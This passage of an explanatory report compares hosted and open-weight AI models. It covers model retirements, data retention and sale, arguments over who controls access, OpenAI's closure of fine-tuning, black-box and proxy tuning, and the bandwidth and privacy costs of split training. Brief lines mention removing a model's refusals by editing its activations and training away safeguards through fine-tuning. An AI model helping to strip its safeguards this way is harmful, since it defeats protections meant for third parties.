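Providers also withdraw old models, usually with a warning. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and three months for specialised versions, such as those for programming. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, and advises customers not to build important products on them unless they can switch to another model quickly. The company can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons.

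The first version of GPT-5 in OpenAI's API is dated 7 August 2025, and OpenAI will shut it down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. OpenAI gave developers six months' notice. Customers of the video model Sora 2 also had six months' notice, but OpenAI withdrew the whole video API in September 2026 and listed no replacement in its notice. Fine-tuned models stop working when OpenAI retires the model they are based on.

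Six months is enough time to change a model's name in a program, but it may not be enough to recheck everything the program does. A newer model can be better on average and still give different answers to the questions a business cares about. A bank or hospital that needs formal approval for each change could spend much of a model's life testing it. Providers have a reasonable motive for retiring old models, which occupy chips that could run newer ones, but customers don't get to decide when switching is worthwhile.

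### What the provider learns about its users

The provider can do the monitoring described earlier only because it can read what people send. Encryption protects a prompt as it crosses the internet, but an ordinary server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. A law firm that uses a hosted model to summarise its clients' files is therefore trusting the provider with those files.

Hosting also changes how that information is likely to leak. Suppose fifty companies run a model on their own machines, and each has a 1% yearly chance of losing its data. On average, one company will lose its data every two years. If all fifty instead use one provider that also has a 1% yearly chance of a breach, the average loss is the same, but breaches happen about once a century and expose all fifty companies. A good provider may have better security than its customers, which would lower the average.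 But it is also a more attractive target, because one break-in exposes every customer's data.

The provider's storage rules determine how much user data a breach could expose. In 2025, OpenAI normally kept API text for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. Storing text for less time protects honest users but makes it harder to find misuse that shows only across many requests, such as distillation. Shevlane thought providers could monitor use while preserving privacy, but listed how to do so as an open question.

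A provider can't always keep its promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI had to preserve new conversations until September.

The company holding the data can also be sold. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot (2026) reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* that 42 attorneys general objected to selling people's conversations. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that user data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts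 and data of people under 18. With a downloaded model, the conversations could have stayed on users' own computers.

### Who decides how people may use the model?

Providers try to prevent outages and data leaks, but the objection that hosting centralises power applies even when everything works. One company decides who may use the model and for what, it makes money from selling access, and the people affected have little way to hold it to account.

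Shevlane accepts that this is an obvious criticism but denies that releasing the weights would solve the problem, drawing on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between having a freedom and having power over others. When a developer releases a model, each user gains the freedom to use it as they like but no say over how other people use it. Someone who objects to automated surveillance, for example, could download a surveillance model but could not stop an employer from using the same one.

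People who speak of "democratising" AI often confuse letting many people use the technology with letting people decide together how it should be used. Shevlane points out that these aims can conflict, because collective decisions about its use are hard to enforce once everyone has a copy.

Giving everyone access to a model also doesn't necessarily make people more equal. Shevlane compares some AI tools to handcuffs. Making handcuffs widely available doesn't spread the power to arrest people, because only the police have the legal authority to use them that way. Similarly, an employee can't put the boss under AI surveillance. Those who already have money, data or legal authority may gain the most from a released model, whereas a host could refuse to serve a government that wanted to use the model for political repression.

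Shevlane's remedy is to take some decisions about access away from the developer. Governments could set rules for access, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, or independent bodies could set the standards. A shared platform could host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who gets access to what. This would also help small laboratories that can't afford to run their own hosting service.

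Defenders of open models reply that deciding how a model may behave is a form of power, and that releasing the weights does distribute that power. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make this point in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A hosted model follows one company's view of what is acceptable, while people who can adapt a downloaded model can set their own limits. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that strict controls on access would concentrate power in the few organisations that still had the full models.

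Shevlane is right that having a copy of the weights gives someone no say in what others do. But the comparison is between releasing a model and hosting it under good public rules, and most users of hosted models have neither the freedom that comes with a copy nor a say in what others do. The handcuffs analogy also fits surveillance software better than a general model that can write a program or explain a medical letter. A small business or a patient can benefit greatly from such a model without any special authority.

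The option of moving to an open-weight model also protects customers, even those who never download one, because a provider that treats them badly risks losing their business. It doesn't protect third parties whom a released model might harm, and Shevlane's argument is strongest where those people are the main concern.

The order against Fable 5 shows a risk in relying on outside control to make hosting democratic. A government overruled a developer, and the developer made changes before the model came back. Nobody could have done that with published weights. But the government acted through a letter without specific reasons, and the users who lost access had no part in the decision. To answer the original complaint, outside rules would need published reasons and a way to appeal.

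### Keeping a way out

Customers can reduce their dependence on a single provider in several ways, which protect against different failures. The easiest is to connect their software to two providers and switch when one fails. This works for most technical faults and for a mistaken ban. Customers need to test the second model in advance, because instructions tuned for one model may work badly on another. Using two providers also gives a second company access to the customer's data.

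Dedicated capacity means paying for computers that the provider reserves for one customer. OpenAI says it may sometimes let developers keep using a retired model this way. This avoids a forced move to a new model, but the customer has to negotiate the price. It does not help if the provider closes the account, receives a government order or goes bankrupt, because the provider still runs the machines.

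Escrow could protect customers if a model developer goes bankrupt. Software companies have long deposited their source code with a neutral third party, which gives it to customers if the company fails or stops supporting the product, and a model developer could deposit its weights on the same terms. However, the deposit would be another copy to steal. Its holder would need security as good as the developer's, and no developer is known to have reached RAND's SL4. Encrypting the weights and dividing the key among several parties would make theft harder. Customers would still need enough chips to run the model, and releasing the weights to all of them would end the secrecy that hosting was meant to protect.

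An open-weight model on the customer's own hardware gives the most independence. Nobody can retire it, close the account or read the prompts remotely without breaking in. The chips for Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $384,000 on the figures given earlier, which is a lot for a machine that mostly stands idle. But a smaller model may be enough to keep essential work going.

Such a fallback does not have to be very reliable. Suppose it works only 95% of the time, but its failures are independent of the provider's. If the main service is down for 44 hours a year, the customer would have neither model for about 2.2 hours. With a second commercial provider that works 99.5% of the time but shares a tenth of its downtime with the first, the customer would have neither for 4.6 hours. In return, the customer accepts weaker answers during an outage and has to maintain the machine and limit misuse by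 its own staff.

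## What customisation do users lose?

Users of a hosted model can change only what they send it, unless the provider also offers training functions, and OpenAI spent 2026 withdrawing its own. For many jobs, a good prompt makes up for the loss. Where it doesn't, researchers have found ways to tune a model without access to its weights, but several of these methods need information that providers have stopped returning.

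### What the weights make possible

| What the owner of the weights can do | What it takes | Closest thing on a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the whole model | Weights and gradients | Hosted fine-tuning, where available |
| Merge two models | The weights of both | Sending requests to each model separately |
| Compress the model | Weights | Choosing a smaller model from the provider's list |
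| Steer it through its activations | Access to the activations as the model runs | Written instructions |
| Pick tokens by custom rules | Logits at every step | Settings such as temperature, where the provider allows them |
| Run it offline | Weights and suitable hardware | None |
| Keep one version for ever | Weights | Dedicated capacity, if the provider agrees |

Retraining can change all of a model's weights or only a few. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which means about 16.8 million numbers for a single matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. LoRA, a popular adapter method, leaves the matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W + BA$. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the owner trains only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* states that LoRA costs less and needs less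 training data, while full fine-tuning can reach a higher quality. The difference in quality probably matters most when a model has a lot to learn, such as a language that barely appeared in its original training data.

Merging combines models without further training. If two developers have tuned the same base model, one for programming and one for German, the owner can add both sets of changes to the base. Where a weight was 0.30 in the base, 0.34 in the programming model and 0.27 in the German one, the merged weight is 0.30 + 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.31. The two sets of changes sometimes interfere with each other, so the owner has to test the result.

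Users who have a model's weights can compress them so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. At half a byte per weight, a model with seven billion weights takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. These users can decide how much accuracy to give up and measure the loss on their own tasks. Customers of a hosted model can only choose from the sizes the provider sells.

Steering changes the activations while the model is running. To make a model more formal, for example, its owner could run it on a hundred formal letters and a hundred casual ones, average the activations for each group at some layer, and subtract the casual average from the formal one to get a vector $v$. Replacing the layer's activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ pushes the model towards formality, and the owner can adjust $\alpha$ to control how strongly. The $5 method of removing refusals, described earlier, was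 a similar edit, which helps explain why providers don't offer steering to everyone.

Custom decoding means choosing tokens by the user's own rules. A hospital that wants only valid billing codes could block every token that would start an invalid one. Providers do some of this on their servers, for instance by forcing an answer into a fixed data format. Many have let customers set the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the server converts them into probabilities. With the toy logits of 2, 1 and 0 used earlier, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first token's probability from 0.67 to 0.87. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it removed the temperature setting, along with token probabilities and a related setting called top-p.

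Users cannot run a hosted model offline, so a ship with a poor connection or a laboratory that forbids outside traffic needs a local copy. A scientist who wants to repeat an experiment on exactly the same model in ten years also needs one.

### What hosted users have instead

Hosted customers customise a model mostly by choosing its input text. They can write detailed instructions and include a few worked examples. They can add retrieval, in which search software finds relevant passages in the customer's documents and pastes them into the prompt. They can also connect tools, so that the model can have the customer's software look up an order or run a calculation and return the result.

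These methods don't change the weights, so a company can correct a wrong document in a minute, whereas a tuned model may keep repeating the error until someone retrains it. Retrieval also lets the reader check which passage an answer came from. But the model starts afresh with every request, so it has to process the same instructions each time and can learn only from the examples that fit in the prompt.

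Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights by training it on many examples. OpenAI's customers could use it freely until the company began closing the service.

### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

OpenAI opened its self-serve fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. Within a year, according to OpenAI, thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) called tuning for that model one of developers' most requested features and said a few dozen examples could be enough for strong results. Training cost $25 per million tokens. Three passes through 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would therefore have cost $75, so the main expense for most customers was probably collecting and checking the examples.

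The company closed the service in stages.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, babbage and davinci stop working |
| 15 December 2026 | The remaining customers can no longer start new training jobs |
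| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini stop working, along with their tuned versions |

As of mid-November, OpenAI gave 6 January 2027 as the cutoff for new jobs. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that the company then moved the cutoff about three weeks earlier, to December.

OpenAI had told customers in May that their tuned models would keep running until the base models were "deprecated". The word confused people because, by OpenAI's definitions, a model becomes deprecated on the day its retirement is announced, months before it shuts down. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) points out that, in practice, tuned models have lasted until the base model shuts down. It also found two sentences left over from 2023 on OpenAI's deprecations page that told customers their tuned models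 would not be affected, but these applied only to earlier retirements.

OpenAI is also shutting down the last tuned models with half the notice that its policy normally promises. It announced on 14 October that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions three months later. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no reason, and that customers cannot repeat their training on any other OpenAI model. A customer who trains a model on the last possible day will be able to use it for about a month.

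For each retired model, OpenAI recommends an ordinary newer one, but some of these won't be available for long either. In August, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.4 nano to customers with a tuned GPT-4.1 nano, and it has since announced that it will shut that model down on 1 April 2027.

### Was tuning still worth it?

OpenAI says it is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because customers need tuning less than they used to. Its email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". Only a year earlier, OpenAI's guide for businesses had compared an ordinary GPT model to a shop-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

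The prices partly support the claim about cost. Suppose a company handles a million requests, each with 500 tokens of input and 100 tokens of output. At the 2024 launch prices, a tuned GPT-4o would have cost $3,375. GPT-6 Luna, the recommended replacement, might need 10,000 tokens of instructions and examples with every request. OpenAI charges a tenth of the usual price for input it has recently stored, so the total would be about $200, excluding the cost of storing the instructions. By default, Luna also reasons before it answers. A thousand tokens of reasoning per request would add $500, bringing the total to about $700, roughly a fifth of the cost of the older model.

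But most of that saving comes from Luna being a newer, cheaper model. If OpenAI let customers tune Luna at the same token prices, they could leave out the long instructions and pay $100 instead of $200, not counting the cost of reasoning. The tuned model might also need less reasoning and so answer faster. Prompting a new model is cheaper than tuning an old one partly because OpenAI never opened self-serve tuning for its newer models.

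Some practitioners agree with OpenAI anyway. Sawers quotes Rinat Abdullin, who founded an AI consultancy and thinks fine-tuning works but is too expensive, slow and risky compared with good prompts, tools and quality checks. Laurie Voss of the monitoring company Arize says a few companies, such as the makers of the programming tools Cursor and Devin, train models more than ever, with their own specialists and chips. Voss says most others have shifted their efforts to the "harness", the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and tests.

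The developers who objected to OpenAI ending fine-tuning tended to have unusual needs. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one used a tuned GPT-4.1 to write a fictional character and had found that prompts and retrieval could not keep the personality consistent. Another said that general models were never accurate enough for specialist professions. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer asked whether the money spent on tuning would be wasted once the base model shut down. Most of it will be, although the customer keeps the training examples and can use them elsewhere. These few complaints show that some customers lose out, but they come only from people who cared enough to post, so we can't tell from them how many do.

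*The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) warns that models may become less adaptable to other people's software, because large developers now train them to work with the developers' own harnesses and on a few favoured uses, especially programming. This would happen just as outsiders lose the means to adjust the models. The counter-argument is that skill at programming and reasoning will carry over to most other work.

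OpenAI may have had other reasons. One forum user guessed that it wanted the chips for something else. Closing the service also removes a way for customers to train away a model's safeguards, though the passage Sawers quotes doesn't mention misuse.

### What the other companies offer

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, Foundry, on different terms. In a post on Microsoft's blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) said that existing customers could keep training those two models there, and that Microsoft keeps tuned models running for a time after it retires the base model. The same model can therefore last longer with one host than with another. But customers can't simply move a tuned model from OpenAI to Microsoft, because they never had the model file.

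Google still offers fine-tuning for Gemini. In June, StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) listed Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 2.5 series as models that users can fine-tune. Despite the headline, the only Pro model it named was 2.5 Pro. Google also offers reinforcement learning fine-tuning. According to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, the tuned model runs on Google's servers like any other.

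Google's customers can still face losing a tuned model before they can tune a newer one. The post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* came from someone whose live service used a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had scheduled Gemini 2.5 Pro to shut down in June 2026 and did not yet allow tuning on any Gemini 3 model.

Anthropic offers very little fine-tuning. Sawers mentions that customers can tune Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, but AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, and only in a single region. Amazon offers more fine-tuning for its own models, including Nova Pro and Nova 2 Lite, and for Meta's Llama.

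Much of the growth is in tuning open-weight models on rented computers. In March, AWS added models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to a fine-tuning service that doesn't require customers to manage any machines (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Other services let customers write more of the training procedure themselves while the gradients stay on the service's computers.

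Providers still offer hosted fine-tuning, but mainly for small, old or open-weight models. A company that wants the strongest available model generally has to use it without fine-tuning.

### Tuning a model from the outside

A user can estimate a gradient without receiving one, provided the service reports the model's error and lets the user vary some numbers that affect it. Let $\theta$ be the list of numbers to tune and $L(\theta)$ the error. The user picks a random direction $z$, takes a small step $\varepsilon$ forwards and another backwards, and compares the two errors:

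$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(\theta + \varepsilon z) - L(\theta - \varepsilon z)}{2\varepsilon}\, z$$

The fraction measures how fast the error changes along $z$. Multiplying it by $z$ turns that one measurement into a guess about every number in the list.

Suppose the user is tuning two numbers and the true gradient, which the user can't see, is (3, 1). Along the direction (1, −1), the error changes at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2, so the guess is (2, −2), which has the wrong sign for the second number. Along (1, 1), the rate is 4 and the guess is (4, 4). The average of the two guesses is the true gradient, (3, 1), but finding it took four queries.

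The guesses get worse as the list gets longer. If each entry of $z$ is +1 or −1 at random, the estimate for number $i$ is

$$\hat{g}_i = g_i + \sum_{j \neq i} g_j z_j z_i$$

This is the true rate plus interference from all the other numbers. The interference averages to zero over many directions, but in any one estimate its expected squared size, summed over all $n$ numbers, is $(n-1)$ times the squared length of the gradient. Averaging $k$ estimates divides that by $k$, so the user needs $n-1$ estimates, or $2(n-1)$ queries, just to make the error no bigger than the gradient itself. This takes about 1,000 queries per training step for 500 numbers, and about 262,000 for the small adapter described above, which covers only one matrix. Someone with the weights gets every rate from one backward calculation.

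Early work on black-box tuning kept the search manageable by tuning very few numbers. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, put 50 invisible "tokens" in front of each input to RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 350 million parameters. Each token consisted of 1,024 adjustable numbers, making 51,200 in all. The team searched only a random 500-dimensional slice of these, trying groups of candidates and moving towards the better ones, and allowed 8,000 queries for each task. With 16 training examples per category, the method beat handwritten prompts and, on average, even fine-tuning with gradients.

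That result is less useful to today's customers than it sounds. With so few examples, ordinary fine-tuning easily learns the examples instead of the task, which makes it a weaker comparison. The tasks were also mostly simple classification. Most importantly, the method needs a service that accepts lists of numbers in place of words and returns probabilities, whereas commercial services normally accept text.

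The dependence on $n$ is also a worst case. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 13-billion-parameter model tuned with two-point estimates came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. A trained model seems to need changes in relatively few directions to learn a new task, so the interference does less damage than in the worst case. However, the method changes the weights directly, so its memory savings only help people who have the weights.

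Proxy-tuning takes a different approach, with small models the user does control. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tuned a small model, compared its logits with those of the untuned version, and added the difference to the logits of a large model:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{large}} + (z_{\text{small, tuned}} - z_{\text{small, untuned}})$$

If the large model's logits are (2, 1, 0) and tuning the small one raised its second logit by 2, the new logits are (2, 3, 0). The second token's probability rises from 0.24 to 0.71, although the large model's weights are unchanged. Using 7-billion-parameter models as proxies, the team closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Meta's tuned version. They also applied the method to GPT-3.5 through its API to update its knowledge of recent events.

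Proxy-tuning requires token probabilities at every step, and the models must share a vocabulary. Customers of GPT-6 Astra can't use it because the model returns no probabilities. Later methods require less access. In *BBox-Adapter*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had the hosted model write several candidate sentences and trained a separate small model to choose between them. This works with text alone and raised accuracy by up to 6.77%, a modest gain given the extra computation needed to generate several candidates.

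The most practical substitute is to automate prompt writing. In *GEPA* (2025), Agrawal, Tan and colleagues had a language model read records of failed attempts, explain what went wrong and propose better instructions. A written explanation can contain far more information about a failure than a single error figure. The method needs only answers from the provider, and it outperformed reinforcement learning by up to 20% with up to 35 times fewer attempts.

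### When a prompt is not enough

Vendors report large gains from fine-tuning, measured against the same model before tuning. *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026) gives an example in which the score of Nova Micro, one of Amazon's smallest models, rose from 41.4% to about 97%. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains* (2025) reports that figure as an average gain over base models. If that gain is relative, a model that scored 50% would score 83% after tuning. A customer deciding whether to tune a small model also needs to know how well a much stronger model would do with a good prompt.

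Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *LoRA Land*, a report from Predibase, which sold fine-tuning. They tuned ten open models of up to about 8 billion parameters on 31 tasks. On average, the tuned models scored 34 points higher than the untuned ones and 10 points higher than GPT-4. However, they gave GPT-4 only simple prompts, and it is now obsolete. Today's best models would probably narrow or reverse the gap on many of those tasks.

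Better prompting can also beat tuning. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, combined several prompting techniques, including retrieval of similar worked examples, and GPT-4 scored 90.2% on a set of medical exam questions. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had special medical training, scored 86.5%. Tuning is a particularly poor way to add facts. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, found that retrieval consistently did better than further training on the relevant text, both for facts covered in the model's earlier training and for new ones.

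In some areas, newer general models have overtaken older tuned ones. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o tuning in August 2024, it highlighted Genie, a programming assistant from Cosine that used a tuned GPT-4o. Genie had just set a record of 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A year later, OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 without any customer tuning, so a company that had spent that year improving its tuned GPT-4o would have done better to wait.

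The loss is likely to be largest where the desired behaviour is hard to describe but easy to show. An insurer might sort claims into 200 categories according to habits that its staff have built up over decades. If it has 50,000 past decisions of 300 tokens each, sending all 15 million tokens with each request would cost $30 at $2 per million. Retrieval can supply the ten most similar cases, which may be enough, but only training can draw on all 50,000 at once. The consistent fictional character is also hard to describe, because a personality shows in thousands of small choices that no set of instructions lists.

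Users also tune models for speed. A small tuned model can answer immediately, while a general one has to process long instructions and reason first. This matters for software that responds as someone types or sorts millions of messages a day. A business may also want to use reinforcement learning to keep improving a model at a task with a clear measure of success, such as whether a program passes its tests. Prompt search can achieve some of this improvement, but only what fits into the instructions.

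Hosted users probably lose little for ordinary drafting, summarising and answering questions from documents. The evidence is weakest for the strongest models, because outsiders can't compare a well-prompted frontier model with a tuned version of the same model if its provider doesn't let anyone tune it.

### Choosing a model that can be changed

Some companies pick open-weight models because they want to adapt them. When OpenAI's Brad Lightcap explained why the company would release one, he listed custom fine-tuning among developers' requests. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor were using Chinese open models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. This fits Voss's description of Cursor as one of the few firms that train continually on data from their own products.

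This evidence doesn't distinguish users' wish to adapt a model from their wish to pay less for it, because businesses that tune a small open model often do so to replace a more expensive hosted one. Amazon's additions to its service suggest that enough customers want tuning to make it worth selling, but they don't show how many would have chosen a closed model if they could have tuned it.

Open weights also let customers keep the same base model when a tuning service closes. If Amazon stopped offering Qwen3, a customer could download the model and tune it again with the same training examples, either on another host or on its own machines. A customer with a tuned GPT-4.1 will still have the examples in January, but will have to start again with a different model.

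## What would it cost to send gradients over the network?

A provider could keep the weights and still let customers run their own training if the two sides exchanged gradients over the internet. A gradient has one number for every weight, so it is as large as the model. How serious a problem this is depends on what data has to be sent.

As an example, a model has 70 billion weights in 80 layers. Each layer represents a token as a list of 8,192 numbers, which is the model's width. Every number takes up two bytes. The customer has a 1 Gbit/s line, which carries 125 megabytes per second. Each training step uses eight texts of 2,048 tokens, or 16,384 tokens.

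### How much data one training step produces

The full gradient has 70 billion numbers, so it takes up 140 GB and takes nearly 19 minutes to send over the line. Computing it is much faster. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, or roughly 7 × 10¹⁵ operations here. Eight chips that each perform 400 trillion operations per second would finish in about two seconds, then sit idle during the transfer. Zelikman, Huang and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Just One Byte (per gradient)* that uploading the gradient of a model about half this size from a phone over a mobile plan would take 14 hours and cost $1,300.

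A customer without the weights would have little use for the full gradient. They could only turn it into an equally large update and send it back, and the provider could compute that update itself.

An adapter's gradient is far smaller. A rank-16 adapter, as in the earlier example, has 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers for a square matrix of this width. Adapting two such matrices in each of the 80 layers takes about 42 million numbers, so the gradient is 84 MB. A trainable prompt of 20 invisible tokens, as in the black-box tuning experiments, has 20 × 8,192 = 163,840 numbers.

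| What crosses the line, one way | Size per step | Time per step | Time for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| Activations at one layer | 268 MB | 2.1 seconds | 36 minutes |
| Gradient of a rank-16 adapter | 84 MB | 0.7 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Gradient of a 20-token prompt | 328 kB | 3 milliseconds | 3 seconds |
| The training text itself | 66 kB | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.5 seconds |

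The last row assumes four bytes per token. Inside the model, each token becomes 8,192 two-byte numbers, so a layer's activations take up 4,096 times as much space as the text they came from.

*Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) describes a service in which the customer holds the adapter and the provider holds everything else. The customer sends a batch of texts with the current adapter, and the server returns the activations from the end of the model. The customer's computer turns these into predictions, compares them with the correct answers, and sends back the gradient of the error with respect to the activations. The server uses this to calculate the adapter's gradient, which the customer then uses to update the adapter.

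The server in this design stores nothing between requests, so each step sends the adapter over the network twice and its gradient once. In the running example, these transfers total 252 MB and take two seconds. For classifying whole texts, the activations add almost nothing, because the server returns only one list of 8,192 numbers per text. The network transfers would therefore take about as long as the computation, which is inconvenient but hardly prohibitive. The provider would have more reason to worry that gradients can reveal weights than about this delay.

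### Splitting the model between two computers

In the service that Zmushko and colleagues describe, the provider still reads the training texts. Split fine-tuning is meant to avoid this by running the first few layers on the customer's computer. In its standard form, a training step goes like this:

1. The customer's computer runs the text through the first layers and sends the resulting activations to the server.
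2. The server runs them through the remaining layers and compares the model's predictions with the correct next tokens.
3. The server works backwards through its own layers, adjusts them, and returns the gradient with respect to the activations it received.
4. The customer's computer continues backwards through the first layers and adjusts those.

Each step sends 268 MB in each direction, which takes 4.3 seconds. But the server needs the correct next tokens to calculate the error. When a language model trains on ordinary text, those tokens are the text itself, shifted by one place.

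"U-shaped" training keeps the tokens on the customer's computer by moving the model's last layer there as well. The server sends its final activations to the customer, who calculates the error and returns a gradient. Each step now requires four transfers over the network, which total 1.07 GB and take 8.6 seconds. The customer's computer also has to stay online throughout training.

In *Just Talk Once*, Geng, Chen and Luo (2026) removed some of these crossings. Many language models use the same table of numbers to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to score possible tokens at the end. The customer can therefore look up the correct token's vector in the table and send that. The server trains its layers to produce outputs close to that vector and unlike the vectors of other tokens, so it never has to send its final activations back to the customer. Geng and colleagues call this L-shaped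 training. The server can also store the vectors, so the customer sends them only once per text.

The one-shot version leaves the customer's layers unchanged. The activations for a given text are then always the same, so the customer can send them once, along with the target vectors, and disconnect. The server can then train its own layers on the stored data for any number of passes.

With 1,000 batches and three passes over them, the running example gives these totals:

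| Method | Total traffic | Time on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Standard split training | 1.6 TB | 3.6 hours |
| U-shaped | 3.2 TB | 7.2 hours |
| L-shaped | 1.9 TB | 4.2 hours |
| One-shot | 0.5 TB | 1.2 hours |

Geng and colleagues tested the methods on five real devices, three Huawei phones and two small Nvidia boards, connected to a server over Wi-Fi. They tuned a model with half a billion weights on a set of multiple-choice questions:

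| Measured result | U-shaped | L-shaped | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total traffic | 4.79 GB | 4.37 GB | 0.98 GB |
| Total time | 253 minutes | 167 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Time the devices were active | 241 minutes | 134 minutes | 5 minutes |

The one-shot version cut traffic by 80% and total time by 82%. On a set of Wikipedia articles, traffic fell from 6.26 GB to 1.15 GB. L-shaped training saved little in total because these figures include the regular exchange of the devices' own layers, which both methods need.

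The comparison doesn't include the one-shot model's accuracy, which may be lower because its first layers can't adapt to the new task. L-shaped training did about as well as U-shaped training in most tests. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, it scored 72.5% on the multiple-choice questions, against 72.7% for U-shaped training. But with one of the other models, it did clearly worse on the Wikipedia text.

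The traffic savings should carry over to larger models, because activations grow with a model's width rather than its total number of weights. *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) reports 326 GB of traffic for training a split model with 1.3 billion weights on questions about everyday physics. A model with 6.7 billion weights, about five times as many, needed 656 GB, only twice as much.

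Split training also requires the provider to hand over part of the model. Two of the 80 layers in the running example would contain about 1.75 billion weights. These would be of little use alone, but a customer who wants to send less data, or none, has to hold more of the model. Shi and colleagues tested a design that lets the customer train entirely offline, using the real first and last layers and a copy of the middle with some layers removed. For the 6.7-billion-weight model, that meant giving the customer 20 of its 32 layers. They left for later work the question of how much this copy reveals about the original model.

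### What activations and gradients reveal about the training data

Customers accept this traffic to keep their text private, but the provider can reconstruct much of the text from the activations. It supplied the first layers, so it knows roughly how they transform text and can train a program to reverse the process. Shi and colleagues tried this against ordinary split training and scored the reconstructed texts from 0 to 100, where the score is roughly the percentage of words recovered in the right order. With the 6.7-billion-weight model, the scores during training were between 85 and 93.

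They then added two defences. One trains the first layers to produce activations that resemble the input less. The other rounds most of the numbers to eight bits, which adds some noise and cuts traffic by up to 74%. Together, the defences reduced the scores to between 28 and 47 and lowered the tuned model's accuracy by 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points. That is a small loss of accuracy for the added protection, but a law firm would still object if an outsider could recover over a quarter of the words in its files.

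Gradients reveal training data too. Suppose a simple model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and its error is the square of the difference from the right answer. If the input is (1, 0, 3) and the model's answer is too high by 0.2, the gradient is 2 × 0.2 × (1, 0, 3) = (0.4, 0, 1.2). Anyone who sees the gradient can read off the input, apart from its scale. A language model's gradient reveals its input in a similar way, through the table that turns tokens into vectors. If the model uses that table only for its input, only the rows for tokens in the batch have a non-zero gradient, so the gradient shows which words the customer used.

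The correct answers can leak even when the customer never sends them. When Zmushko and colleagues trained a model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the gradients that the customer sends to the server fell into two clear groups, one for each answer. A provider could sort the reviews with a standard clustering method and then only have to guess which group was positive. The activations began to separate in the same way as training went on.

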